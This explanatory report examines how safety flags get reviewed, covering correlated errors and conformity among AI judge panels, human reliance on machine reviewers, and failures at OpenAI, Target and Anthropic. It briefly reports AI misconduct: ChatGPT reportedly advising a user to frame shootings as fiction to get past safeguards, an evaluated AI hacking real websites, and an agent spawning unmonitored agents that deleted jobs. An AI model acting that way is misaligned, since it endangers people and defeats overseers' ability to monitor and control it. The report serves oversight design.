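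Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, which could exempt many of the systems that matter most.

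Article 14(5) will not apply until 2 December 2027, under an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI (available on EUR-Lex). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Systems already in use by that date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

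Like Meta's rule, Article 14(5) guards against wrongful action but doesn't help with matches that the system misses. How well it works will depend on how "separately" is interpreted, because the law doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a recital, which explains the law's purpose, allows one of the two to be the system's operator. An operator who calls a colleague over and says "this is him, isn't it?" would be doing what most of the nurses did. Even two people who work apart will make some of the same mistakes, because the system tends to wrongly match people who look alike.

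## What changes when some of the reviewers are AI systems?

AI systems already do most of the first-pass review of flags at AI companies. Some of the failures described so far should matter less among AI reviewers, because software can assign each case to exactly one of them. However, AI reviewers often make the same mistakes, and people may read a case less carefully when an AI has already reviewed it.

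### Shared mistakes

Suppose a team gives the flag about the logging tool to three AI reviewers, and all three close it without seeing each other's verdicts. If the models share a blind spot, the three verdicts together may be little better evidence than one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guesses. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

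Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from high accuracy alone. They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that tended to share their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

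This is a concern when the reviewer resembles the agent, as at Anthropic, where versions of Claude read the transcripts of the company's own agents. If an agent mistakes a harmful step for a routine one, a similar model may well make the same mistake when it reviews the transcript. Both studies used exam questions or CVs, though, so they don't show how often models misjudge the same flags.

### What a panel is worth

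A formula from survey research converts a panel of similar reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones. Let v be the variance of one reviewer's errors. If the errors of n reviewers are unrelated, their average has variance v/n. If every pair of reviewers correlates at r, the variance rises to v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The panel's average is then only as precise as that of a smaller, independent panel, whose size is

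n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is two in this case.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which gave the nine models 2.2 effective votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a team needs cases with known answers to know which member is best.

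Many of these sentences are ambiguous, so an "error" may just be a minority opinion. But the nine models were still worth only 2.7 on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8. That comparison may favor people somewhat, since the answer key was based on their own answers.

Agreement among the models was weaker evidence than it looked. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Disagreement was still useful. If a person had read the 681 items on which the models disagreed and judged them all correctly, errors would have fallen from 280 under majority voting to 29.

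*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that a panel's vote can miss correct answers that some of its members gave. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A team that sent every disagreement to a competent lawyer would overlook errors on at most 1.6% of questions. Doing so resembles letting either reviewer act on a flag, and it has the same drawback of false alarms.

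*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models than Kohli's, including a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges picked the better of two chatbot answers, first in 400 general pairs and then in 300 pairs about safety.

| Panel | Pairs | Average judge is right | Correlation of errors | Independent judges it is worth | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
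| Three frontier models | General | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three frontier models | Safety | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Five small open models | General | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Five small open models | Safety | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| Six frontier and five small models | General | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
| Six frontier and five small models | Safety | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

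The safety pairs are closer to the work of reviewing flags. On these pairs, a majority vote of the three frontier models did slightly worse than those models did individually, on average. The panels' scores differ here by only a few points, or about ten pairs, so their ranking could be due to chance.

A panel that is equivalent to more independent judges can still be a worse panel. Under the two-reader formula from the previous section, two frontier models that are each right on 92% of the general pairs, with errors that correlate at 0.56, would both be wrong on about 5% of them. Two of the small models would both be wrong on about 16%, despite their lower correlation, because each makes so many more mistakes. A team should therefore not choose weak reviewers just because their errors are less correlated.

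### Whether mixing models helps

Using several copies of one model improves accuracy very little, at least on short questions. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 between copies of the same small Qwen3 model. One copy of the smallest model was right 46.3% of the time, and a jury of five copies was right 48.2% of the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether models from different developers are less correlated than models from the same one. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same developer correlated at about 0.44, only slightly more than the 0.39 for models from different developers. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Hossain and colleagues also found almost no difference between frontier models from one provider and those from several. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations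 of models and prompts to check product data for online shops, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its panel of 21 was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges but still did better than any of its members.

These results are compatible if some of the judges within a family in *SynthAVE* were the same model with a different prompt, as the description suggests. Replacing a near-copy with another company's model would then help a lot, but replacing one frontier model with another would help less. The lowest correlation Hossain and colleagues found, 0.07, was between frontier models and small ones. They could not explain why frontier models share so many errors.

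### AI reviewers that see each other's verdicts

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people sometimes give an obviously wrong answer because everyone else in the group has given it. Researchers have since run many versions of this experiment on language models.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes a simple experiment with 23 open models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that several other models all disagreed with it. When the others were wrong, the model gave up a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions where it had to recall a fact without options to choose from.

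Models can also learn from others, but less readily than they are misled. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), unanimous wrong peers raised the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 62.9%. Unanimous correct peers raised the share of wrong answers that models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%. Question difficulty may explain part of this difference, because the answers that needed fixing were on questions the models found harder.

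Telling a model to stand firm doesn't solve the problem. *Conformity Mitigations* found that this also made models reject correct peers, since a model that can't tell who is right can only give more weight to its own answer or to the group's. Hiding the verdicts until every reviewer has finished avoids the pressure to conform, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that the models would have shared anyway.

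*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and found that peer pressure shifted their answers more, on average, as the number of other participants rose from one to five, but that the effect changed little between five and ten. Hardly any model moved towards a far-fetched answer. This is only partly reassuring, because the errors that matter in a queue are usually plausible. An AI reviewer probably won't agree that a recipe is malware just because two others have said so, but it might agree that switching off a logging tool was routine maintenance.

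A single dissenter often makes it easier for a person to disagree with a group, but the effect of dissent on language models seems to depend on their size. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), each model faced seven peers, and the number who opposed the wrong answer varied. Large models conformed in 7.1% of cases when no peers opposed it, 4.3% when two did and 0.3% when four did. The smallest models conformed in 27.8% of cases with no dissenters and 25.2% with two, and dropped to 3.5% only when the dissenters were in the majority. An earlier test, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), found that a single dissenter did not reduce conformity and could increase it. So a team that relies on one sceptical AI reviewer to keep the others from conforming should probably not use small models for the rest.

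Discussion also makes a group's answers more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) asked up to 30 copies of a model to answer questions and then revise their answers after reading each other's. On hard arithmetic problems, the answers of 30 copies that debated varied only as much as those of 1.8 independent copies, compared with about six for copies that did not see each other's work. Individual copies became more accurate after debating, but they improved about as much when each reread only its own answer, which suggests that the benefit came from reconsidering their answers.

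### Whether AI reviewers loaf

Bertalanič and Fortuna named their paper after Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. But their experiment measured how similar the models' answers were, not how much effort each model made.

Shehata and Li (2026) ran the closest thing to a bystander experiment in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. They gave three models difficult tasks along with wrong verdicts attributed to up to five other AI reviewers. With two such reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on one set of tasks and from 100% to 23% on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro also got worse, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected however many reviewers there were. The order of the reviewers also affected accuracy. In one case, swapping two of them raised it from 37% to 61%.

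Shehata and Li call this loafing, but much of it looks more like conformity. In one set of trials, the model's reasoning was sound 68% of the time, but its final answer was right only 23% of the time. It had often done the work and then discarded the result, whereas a loafing reviewer would have skipped the work. Some other failures, in which a model stopped engaging with the task, are more like loafing.

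To test this directly, researchers could tell an AI reviewer that others will read the same transcript, without revealing their verdicts, and measure how much of the transcript it reads and what it misses. Nobody appears to have published such a test. One reason to expect a weaker effect than in people is that an AI reviewer, unlike the participants in the chemical plant study, has no second task to save its energy for. But language models learn from human writing and might imitate human habits, so running the test would be better than relying on this argument. Until someone does, a team can avoid telling its AI reviewers about each other.

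### People who review after a machine

Most people who review flags see a case only after a machine has sorted or summarised it. In 2023 the Berlin researchers tested how this affects a person's attention by replacing the human partner with a robot arm called Panda.

*Lean back or lean in?* reports an experiment in which 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student had uncovered. Some students worked alone. The others received boards that Panda had supposedly inspected first, with the defects it had found marked in red. A script actually supplied the marks. It correctly marked all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session but omitted five of the 24 in the last quarter.

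Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students who worked after the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups uncovered about the same area, spent about the same time on each image, and gave similar ratings for their own effort and sense of responsibility. The researchers concluded that students with a robot partner had kept moving the mouse over the boards but stopped attending properly to what they saw, which they call "looking but not seeing".

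This result complicates the use of reading times to detect loafing. In the chemical plant, a log of clicks showed that people with partners clicked less, but a log of the circuit-board task would have shown nothing wrong. Similarly, a manager could not rule out loafing by checking that every reviewer had scrolled through the whole transcript.

The evidence is not strong, because it rests on five defects per student and the difference would just miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the difference. Students with the robot saw 240 images in a row without one, while those who worked alone had found dozens of defects by then. People are poor at spotting things they rarely see, so detection could have dropped even if nobody was relying on the robot. In a real queue, reliance and rarity would usually occur together, because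 a good filter leaves few mistakes to find.

The robot and the student together still did much better than a student alone. If students left the robot's correct marks in place, each pair found about 94 of the 96 defects, compared with about 77 for a student working alone. The lapse in attention made each pair miss roughly one more defect. The lapse would matter more if the defects the robot missed were the most dangerous ones.

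The experiment lasted about 90 minutes, and longer shifts might make the problem worse. Linda Onnasch, the study's senior researcher, expects a greater loss of motivation when work is routine and people get little feedback (quoted in Brewer Gillham, 2023, *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*).

There is less evidence on people who review after a language model. The coding study from the previous section had no group that worked without an AI agent, so it can't show whether the agent made people less careful. The breast-screening trial tested software that reads images, not a language model.

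An AI reviewer's notes can also be hard to check. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the work of junior auditors. Huang and colleagues noticed that the agents described at length how they reached an answer but were less clear about what the evidence showed. The agents also wrote in fragments and formatted their spreadsheets badly, which made more work for the next reader. The study did not measure how many errors people missed as a result. A person checking a flag against notes like these may be tempted to accept the verdict without checking it further.

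### What AI reviewers do better

An AI reviewer can read cases that no person would reach. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used models to search millions of conversations for misbehaviour by ChatGPT. The models looked for conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, then worked out whether ChatGPT was to blame. They found some problems that the users didn't seem to have noticed. More capable models were better at this. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 did, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. So although stronger models' errors overlap more, these models also make fewer errors.

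Reading every flag is no longer prohibitively expensive. In *FinancialAuditBench*, an agent had to search a folder of 179 files on average to complete one audit spreadsheet. This cost about $0.40 with GPT-5.6 Terra and $3.30 with Claude Opus 5.5. If a flag cost the same to review, a company with 100,000 flags a week would pay $40,000 to $330,000 a week to review them all. This is only a rough guide, because a flag might take more or less work than an audit spreadsheet.

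AI reviewers also make coordination easier. A program can assign each flag to one reviewer, or to exactly three, and no reviewer will skip a long transcript in the hope that a colleague takes it. The team can also deliberately vary its reviewers, for example by giving one model the agent's explanation and another the server's records, as suggested earlier for people.

Even rerunning the same model may help on long tasks. When Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each audit task eight times, it passed all eight attempts on 44% of tasks and none on 13%, so on the rest the outcome depended on the run. The published pass rates imply a correlation of a little under 0.6 between two runs. This is far lower than the correlation between copies of a small model on short questions, but it still means that a panel of such runs, however large, is worth only about two independent ones.

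Huang and colleagues also tested AI systems as second reviewers. They gave ten models the same 45 completed audit spreadsheets and told them to correct any errors while leaving correct work alone. A spreadsheet passed only if it met every item on a checklist written with professional auditors, which averaged about ten items. Thirteen spreadsheets passed before review. That number rose to 28 after review by Claude Opus 5.5, to 21 after review by Grok 4.6, and to only 15 after review by GPT-6 Astra or either of two other models. Each model reviewed each spreadsheet once, so small differences between models could be luck.

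Every model raised the average score, but some individual spreadsheets scored lower after review than before. The formulas in the previous section leave out this kind of harm because they assume that a second reader can only add to what the first one caught, which is true if either reader can raise the alarm. A second reviewer who can overwrite the first one's work can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In a queue of flags, an AI reviewer that can close cases a colleague has marked as serious could close one that the colleague had marked correctly.

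How carefully an AI reviewer works also depends on how much reasoning it does before answering, which many models let the user set. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra complete the audit spreadsheets, it passed 24% of the time at the lowest setting, which cost $1.32 per task, and 71% of the time at the highest, which cost $8.27. A company with a growing queue might lower the setting to save money. All of its AI reviewers would then become less careful at once, but the queue would still show that they had read every case.

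## Why can a case be seen by many people and still not be acted on?

Reviewers who recognise a serious case often can't act on it themselves, so they have to pass it on or persuade someone with more authority. In 2025, OpenAI employees read the violent ChatGPT conversations of a user in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Some reportedly wanted to tell the police, but the company did not do so, and eight months later the user killed eight people. In 2013, one security team at the American retailer Target warned another about a break-in, and the second team did not act. At Anthropic, by contrast, a software setting kept a whole class of flags from reaching any reviewer for eleven months.

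### The account that OpenAI banned

In June 2025 the user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's automated system detected the account. Reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI and the people suing it agree on these facts.

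Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had referred users to the police only if it found "credible and imminent planning" of violence, and O'Leary wrote that it had not found this in the account in June 2025. The company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria if the company discovered it today.

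O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to revise its criteria before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, reviewing recently banned accounts again could have led to a referral in time. She does not mention such a review. Review teams normally work on open cases, so a new threshold applies only to new flags unless someone decides to reopen old cases. Whether reopening them was practical depends on how many accounts OpenAI had banned for violence.

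The ban closed the case but did not remove the danger. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. The company discovered it only after her name became public. A ban also works poorly with a threshold that requires imminent danger, because after banning someone whose threat is credible but not yet imminent, the company can't see whether it is becoming imminent unless it finds the person's next account.

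### Who made the decision

What happened inside OpenAI is less certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that about a dozen employees discussed the conversations. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

By November 2026, victims' families, survivors, the British Columbia government and the local school district had brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed the threat was credible and recommended contacting the authorities. This claim may not independently support the Wall Street Journal's story, because British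 Columbia based its version partly on the Journal's reporting and partly on whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes a further allegation from thirty people who were present at the shooting and sued in September. They say that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. One plaintiff, a teacher, alleges "on information and belief" that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision. That legal phrase means the plaintiff believes the claim but does not know it first-hand.

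Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended telling the police or who made the final decision.

No court has ruled on these questions, and the lawsuits could end before one does. In September, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported OpenAI's first argument, that the cases belonged in British Columbia. In November the company added that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who in California must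 protect people a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If the judge accepts that the company had no duty to warn anyone, it may not matter legally who decided against a warning.

On 3 December the judge ordered OpenAI's chat logs from the user to be released on 8 December, except for passages such as advice on weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should help outsiders judge how credible the threat looked in June 2025. They won't show who overruled whom, because they don't include what OpenAI's employees told each other. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy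 order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Whether this was diffusion of responsibility

Some of OpenAI's employees reportedly pressed their managers to act, whereas the students on the intercom held back when they thought others were listening. If these reports are right, diffusion of responsibility was not the main problem.

The volunteer's dilemma doesn't fit either, because it assumes that one person's action is enough. The reviewers could apparently only recommend a referral, so more reviewers would have made little difference. Suppose that each reader of a dangerous conversation has a 50% chance of recommending a referral, and that the person in charge accepts 20% of recommended cases, however many readers recommend them. With one reader, the chance of a referral is 10%. With twelve readers, somebody will almost certainly recommend it, but the chance of a referral is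 only about 20%. To raise it further, the company would have to change who decides or what the decision-maker requires.

Some diffusion of responsibility may also have happened. Only "some" of the dozen reportedly urged management to act, and the others may have thought their colleagues had said enough. Managers who share a decision can also each feel only partly responsible for it. The published accounts don't show whether this happened.

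By the test in the first section, this was a coordination failure only if the same people would have done better with responsibility divided differently. On OpenAI's account, they would not have, because anyone who applied the threshold faithfully would have reached the same answer, so the fault was in the threshold, which the company has since changed. On the plaintiffs' account, the company took the decision away from the people who had read the conversations and understood them best. If so, letting those people decide would have changed the outcome, and this was a coordination failure.

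The two sides may disagree less about the facts than they seem to. The plaintiffs say the investigators found a "credible" threat, while OpenAI's threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent. The attack came eight months later, so a reviewer could reasonably have judged in June 2025 that the danger was real but not imminent. In that case, both the investigators' assessment of the danger and management's application of the threshold could have been correct.

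Disputes about authority are hard to resolve even when everyone acts in good faith. An investigator knows the conversation, a lawyer knows what the company may disclose, and a manager knows how the company has treated similar cases. If a referral needs all three to agree, and each independently approves 80% of the cases that deserve one, only about 51% of those cases get through. If it is also unclear who has the final say, a case can wait while each expects the others to decide, or the most senior person may settle it without having read the conversation.

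Past decisions can also change what reviewers recommend. If managers reject most recommendations to call the police, reviewers will probably stop making the ones they expect to be rejected. Managers then see fewer borderline cases and may conclude that dangerous users are rarer than they are. There is no sign that this happened at OpenAI in 2025, but a company would find it hard to notice, since its records would show reviewers and managers agreeing more often.

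### Reasons for a high threshold

A high threshold protects people who have done nothing wrong. O'Leary points out that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, the vast majority of them responsibly. Many users who write about violence are angry, joking, frightened or working on a novel. A police visit could seriously harm some of them, especially someone in a mental health crisis.

Needless police contacts can add up quickly. In a hypothetical year, a company's reviewers read the conversations of 10,000 users who mention violence, ten of whom will later attack someone. The company can choose a strict rule or a looser one.

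| Rule | Users referred | Future attackers among them | Referrals per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 4 | 50 |
| Looser | 2,000 | 8 | 250 |

The looser rule identifies four more attackers but adds 1,800 referrals, or 450 for each additional attacker. That may be worthwhile if the police respond with a phone call and a records check, but much less so if they send armed officers. The police would also have to find the eight attackers among 2,000 referrals, so they would face the same problems with a shared queue of their own.

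The choice is harder when a conversation is presented as fiction. The Canadian Press cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge user to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. A conversation that follows this advice can look like a writer's research, so a rule broad enough to cover it will also cover some writers.

On the other hand, a threshold that looks sensible for one company can be too high when the evidence is spread over several. The Decoder reports that the user had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox, a gaming platform. Neither company would normally see the other's evidence, but the police could have combined the two. If every company waits until its own evidence is conclusive, nobody may ever combine it. This is the problem of one event producing several flags, but here the flags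 are in different companies' queues.

If any single reviewer could override the threshold, whether a user ended up in a police file would depend partly on who opened the case. Reddit moderators on the same team often disagree about a comment, and judging whether a stranger will commit murder is harder. A fixed threshold treats users more consistently and lets the company explain its decisions.

A fixed threshold can't anticipate every dangerous case. OpenAI effectively accepted this when it stopped expecting a user to spell out the target, means and timing. A company can keep a high threshold for routine cases and still let a named person make exceptions, as long as reviewers know who that person is. The exceptions would produce some needless referrals, but the company would also learn from them where its threshold was failing before an attack happened.

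### The alerts that Target passed on

In the Target case, the attackers already had tools running inside the company's network when the warnings arrived. They had got in with a login stolen from a small heating and refrigeration contractor. They then installed malicious software on the tills to copy customers' card details, and on a server to send the stolen data out. The breach affected as many as 110 million customers.

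The main public analysis is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the committee's majority staff wrote from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation. On 30 November, the attackers reportedly installed three versions of the software they used to send out data, and they updated it twice around midnight between 2 and 3 December. Target's FireEye security product raised an urgent alert each time. Target's antivirus software had already detected suspicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November.

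Bloomberg Businessweek, the source for the staff's description of these alerts, also reported that specialists in Bangalore saw them and notified Target's security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target said in March 2014 that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up.

The detection worked and at least some of the alerts reached the people who could act, but the malicious software stayed in place. The attackers began transferring the data out on 2 December, two days after the first FireEye alert. Acting on that alert before then could probably have prevented the transfer. Target officials testified that they learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Department of Justice contacted them.

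If Target's statement is accurate, this was at least partly a mistake of judgement. The Minneapolis team looked at the evidence and underestimated it, as a reviewer working alone might have done. The handover could have made that mistake more likely, because a person who receives a summary knows less than the person who wrote it. It could also have made the mistake harder to correct, because the Bangalore team had done its part once it notified Minneapolis and may have had no reason to ask later what happened.

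Passing a case on can look like resolving it, because the case disappears from the first reviewer's list and may be counted as completed work. The first reviewer assumes that the next team will investigate, while the next team assumes that the first would have phoned if the matter were urgent. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they can leave nobody investigating the case. This is a guess about what people at Target thought, but any tiered queue can fail in this way, even if nobody is lazy. The second reviewer may also give the case less attention because a competent colleague has already looked at it, as the second checkers in Berlin did.

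The same thing can happen between shifts. The last two updates to the software came just before and just after midnight, so if a team had changed shifts at midnight, each shift would have seen only one alert. Someone who saw both would have realized that the attacker was still at work. The incoming shift can connect the two alerts only if the outgoing shift mentions the first one or leaves it open.

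A case can get lost each time it is handed over. If one handover in twenty goes wrong, a case that passes from a filter to a first reader, then to a specialist, a manager and a lawyer has about a 19% chance of getting lost over those four handovers. Adding a tier may bring in valuable expertise, but that expertise has to improve decisions enough to outweigh the added risk of losing cases.

The default outcome when nobody decides also matters. Target had not allowed FireEye to delete malicious software automatically, so the attackers' tools would stay until a person removed them. Automatic deletion can break legitimate programs, which is a good reason to want a person involved. But requiring a person also meant that the tools would stay if someone hesitated, a message was lost or an alert was closed by mistake. Similarly, the police heard nothing from OpenAI unless somebody decided to refer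 a case to them. One remedy is to set a deadline after which someone must decide.

### The flags that never reached Anthropic's reviewers

At Anthropic, the failure came before anyone could review, escalate or dismiss a case. AI companies pay outside contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the results in training. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but it did not apply them to these contractor conversations until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The facts come from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and nobody appears to dispute them.

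The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking harmful exchanges and the system from recording which exchanges they would have flagged, so reviewers received nothing from this traffic. In Scott Sagan's terms this was a common-mode error, because one fault disabled both the blocking and the means of alerting reviewers when something got through.

Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring, but staff read only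 transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so they would not have seen any dangerous conversation it missed.

By the test used for Tumbler Ridge, the reviewers did not have a coordination failure. Dividing the work differently would not have helped, because the flags never reached them. The problem may have been further up. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, written while the gap was still open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so it seems that nobody had the job of checking whether the classifiers covered those platforms.

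Other protections could have made that omission seem safe. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and someone at Anthropic might have relied on that vetting, just as a vendor might have relied on Anthropic's classifiers. Relying on either would have been a mistake. Anthropic now says that many vendors' screening could not have stopped someone seeking a biological weapon, who could probably have got a job with one of them. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic or a vendor consciously reasoned this way, but with tiers of protection, as with tiers of reviewers, people can easily assume that another tier is handling the problem.

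The discovery led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The company also wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist without its knowledge. thezvi agrees that this is the main worry, and notes how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. In another case thezvi describes, Anthropic's evaluations unintentionally gave an AI internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

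People can also learn of a monitoring gap from the damage before any monitor detects it. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a case in which an employee's AI agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, and people discovered the unmonitored agents because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

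Missing flags are hard to notice because an empty queue looks the same whether nothing harmful has happened or the monitor is off. A sudden drop might have alerted the human-feedback reviewers, but the gap began when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, so they had no earlier level to compare against. The deliberate tests were probably the best chance to find the gap early. Testers were trying to get dangerous answers out of the models, and Sonnet 5 rated at least 378 of their transcripts as high-risk. Anyone who had checked for the flags those attempts should have raised would have found none.

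## Which ways of assigning cases prevent these failures?

A queue that gives each flag to one person before anyone reads it prevents most accidental duplicates. Naming an owner and setting a deadline make a case less likely to stall after someone has read it. The best evidence for naming an owner is a randomised trial on code reviews at Meta. Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on AI flags, and some of them work against each other.

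### Claims that expire

A claim stops colleagues from opening a case that a reviewer is already reading. But if that reviewer goes home ill, the claim still keeps everyone else away from the case. A time limit on claims solves this by returning the case to the queue.

Hive's *Integrate Human in the Loop Moderation*, a guide to the company's moderation software, describes such a system. When the software assigns a post to a moderator, it removes the post from every list where others could find it. The moderator gets eight posts at a time and has five minutes to submit decisions, or about 37 seconds per post. After that, the posts return to the queue for someone else.

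Five minutes would be far too short for agent transcripts. If the five reviewers in the running example work eight-hour days, they have an average of 24 minutes per flag. Suppose that three quarters of the 100 flags take 12 minutes and the rest take an hour.

| How long a claim lasts | Flags that return while someone is still reading them | Longest time an abandoned flag stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
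| 10 minutes | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 25 | 30 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 0 | 90 minutes |
| No limit | 0 | Indefinitely |

With a 30-minute limit, the queue offers every long flag to a second reviewer when the first is halfway through it. If the second reviewer starts at once and stops when the first one finishes, the team loses 12.5 of its 40 hours a day. A 90-minute limit prevents these duplicates, but if a reviewer claims the flag about the logging tool and then leaves, the tool could stay off for another 90 minutes before anyone else looks at the flag.

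A short time limit on claims works better if reviewers can renew them. After 20 minutes, the software could show a prompt for reviewers to confirm they are still reading, and release the flag only if they don't respond. It shouldn't rely on mouse and keyboard activity in the queue, because reviewers often leave the queue to look for context.

A difficult flag could still circulate for days if each reviewer opens it and then lets the claim lapse. The queue should therefore send a flag to a senior person after the second lapse.

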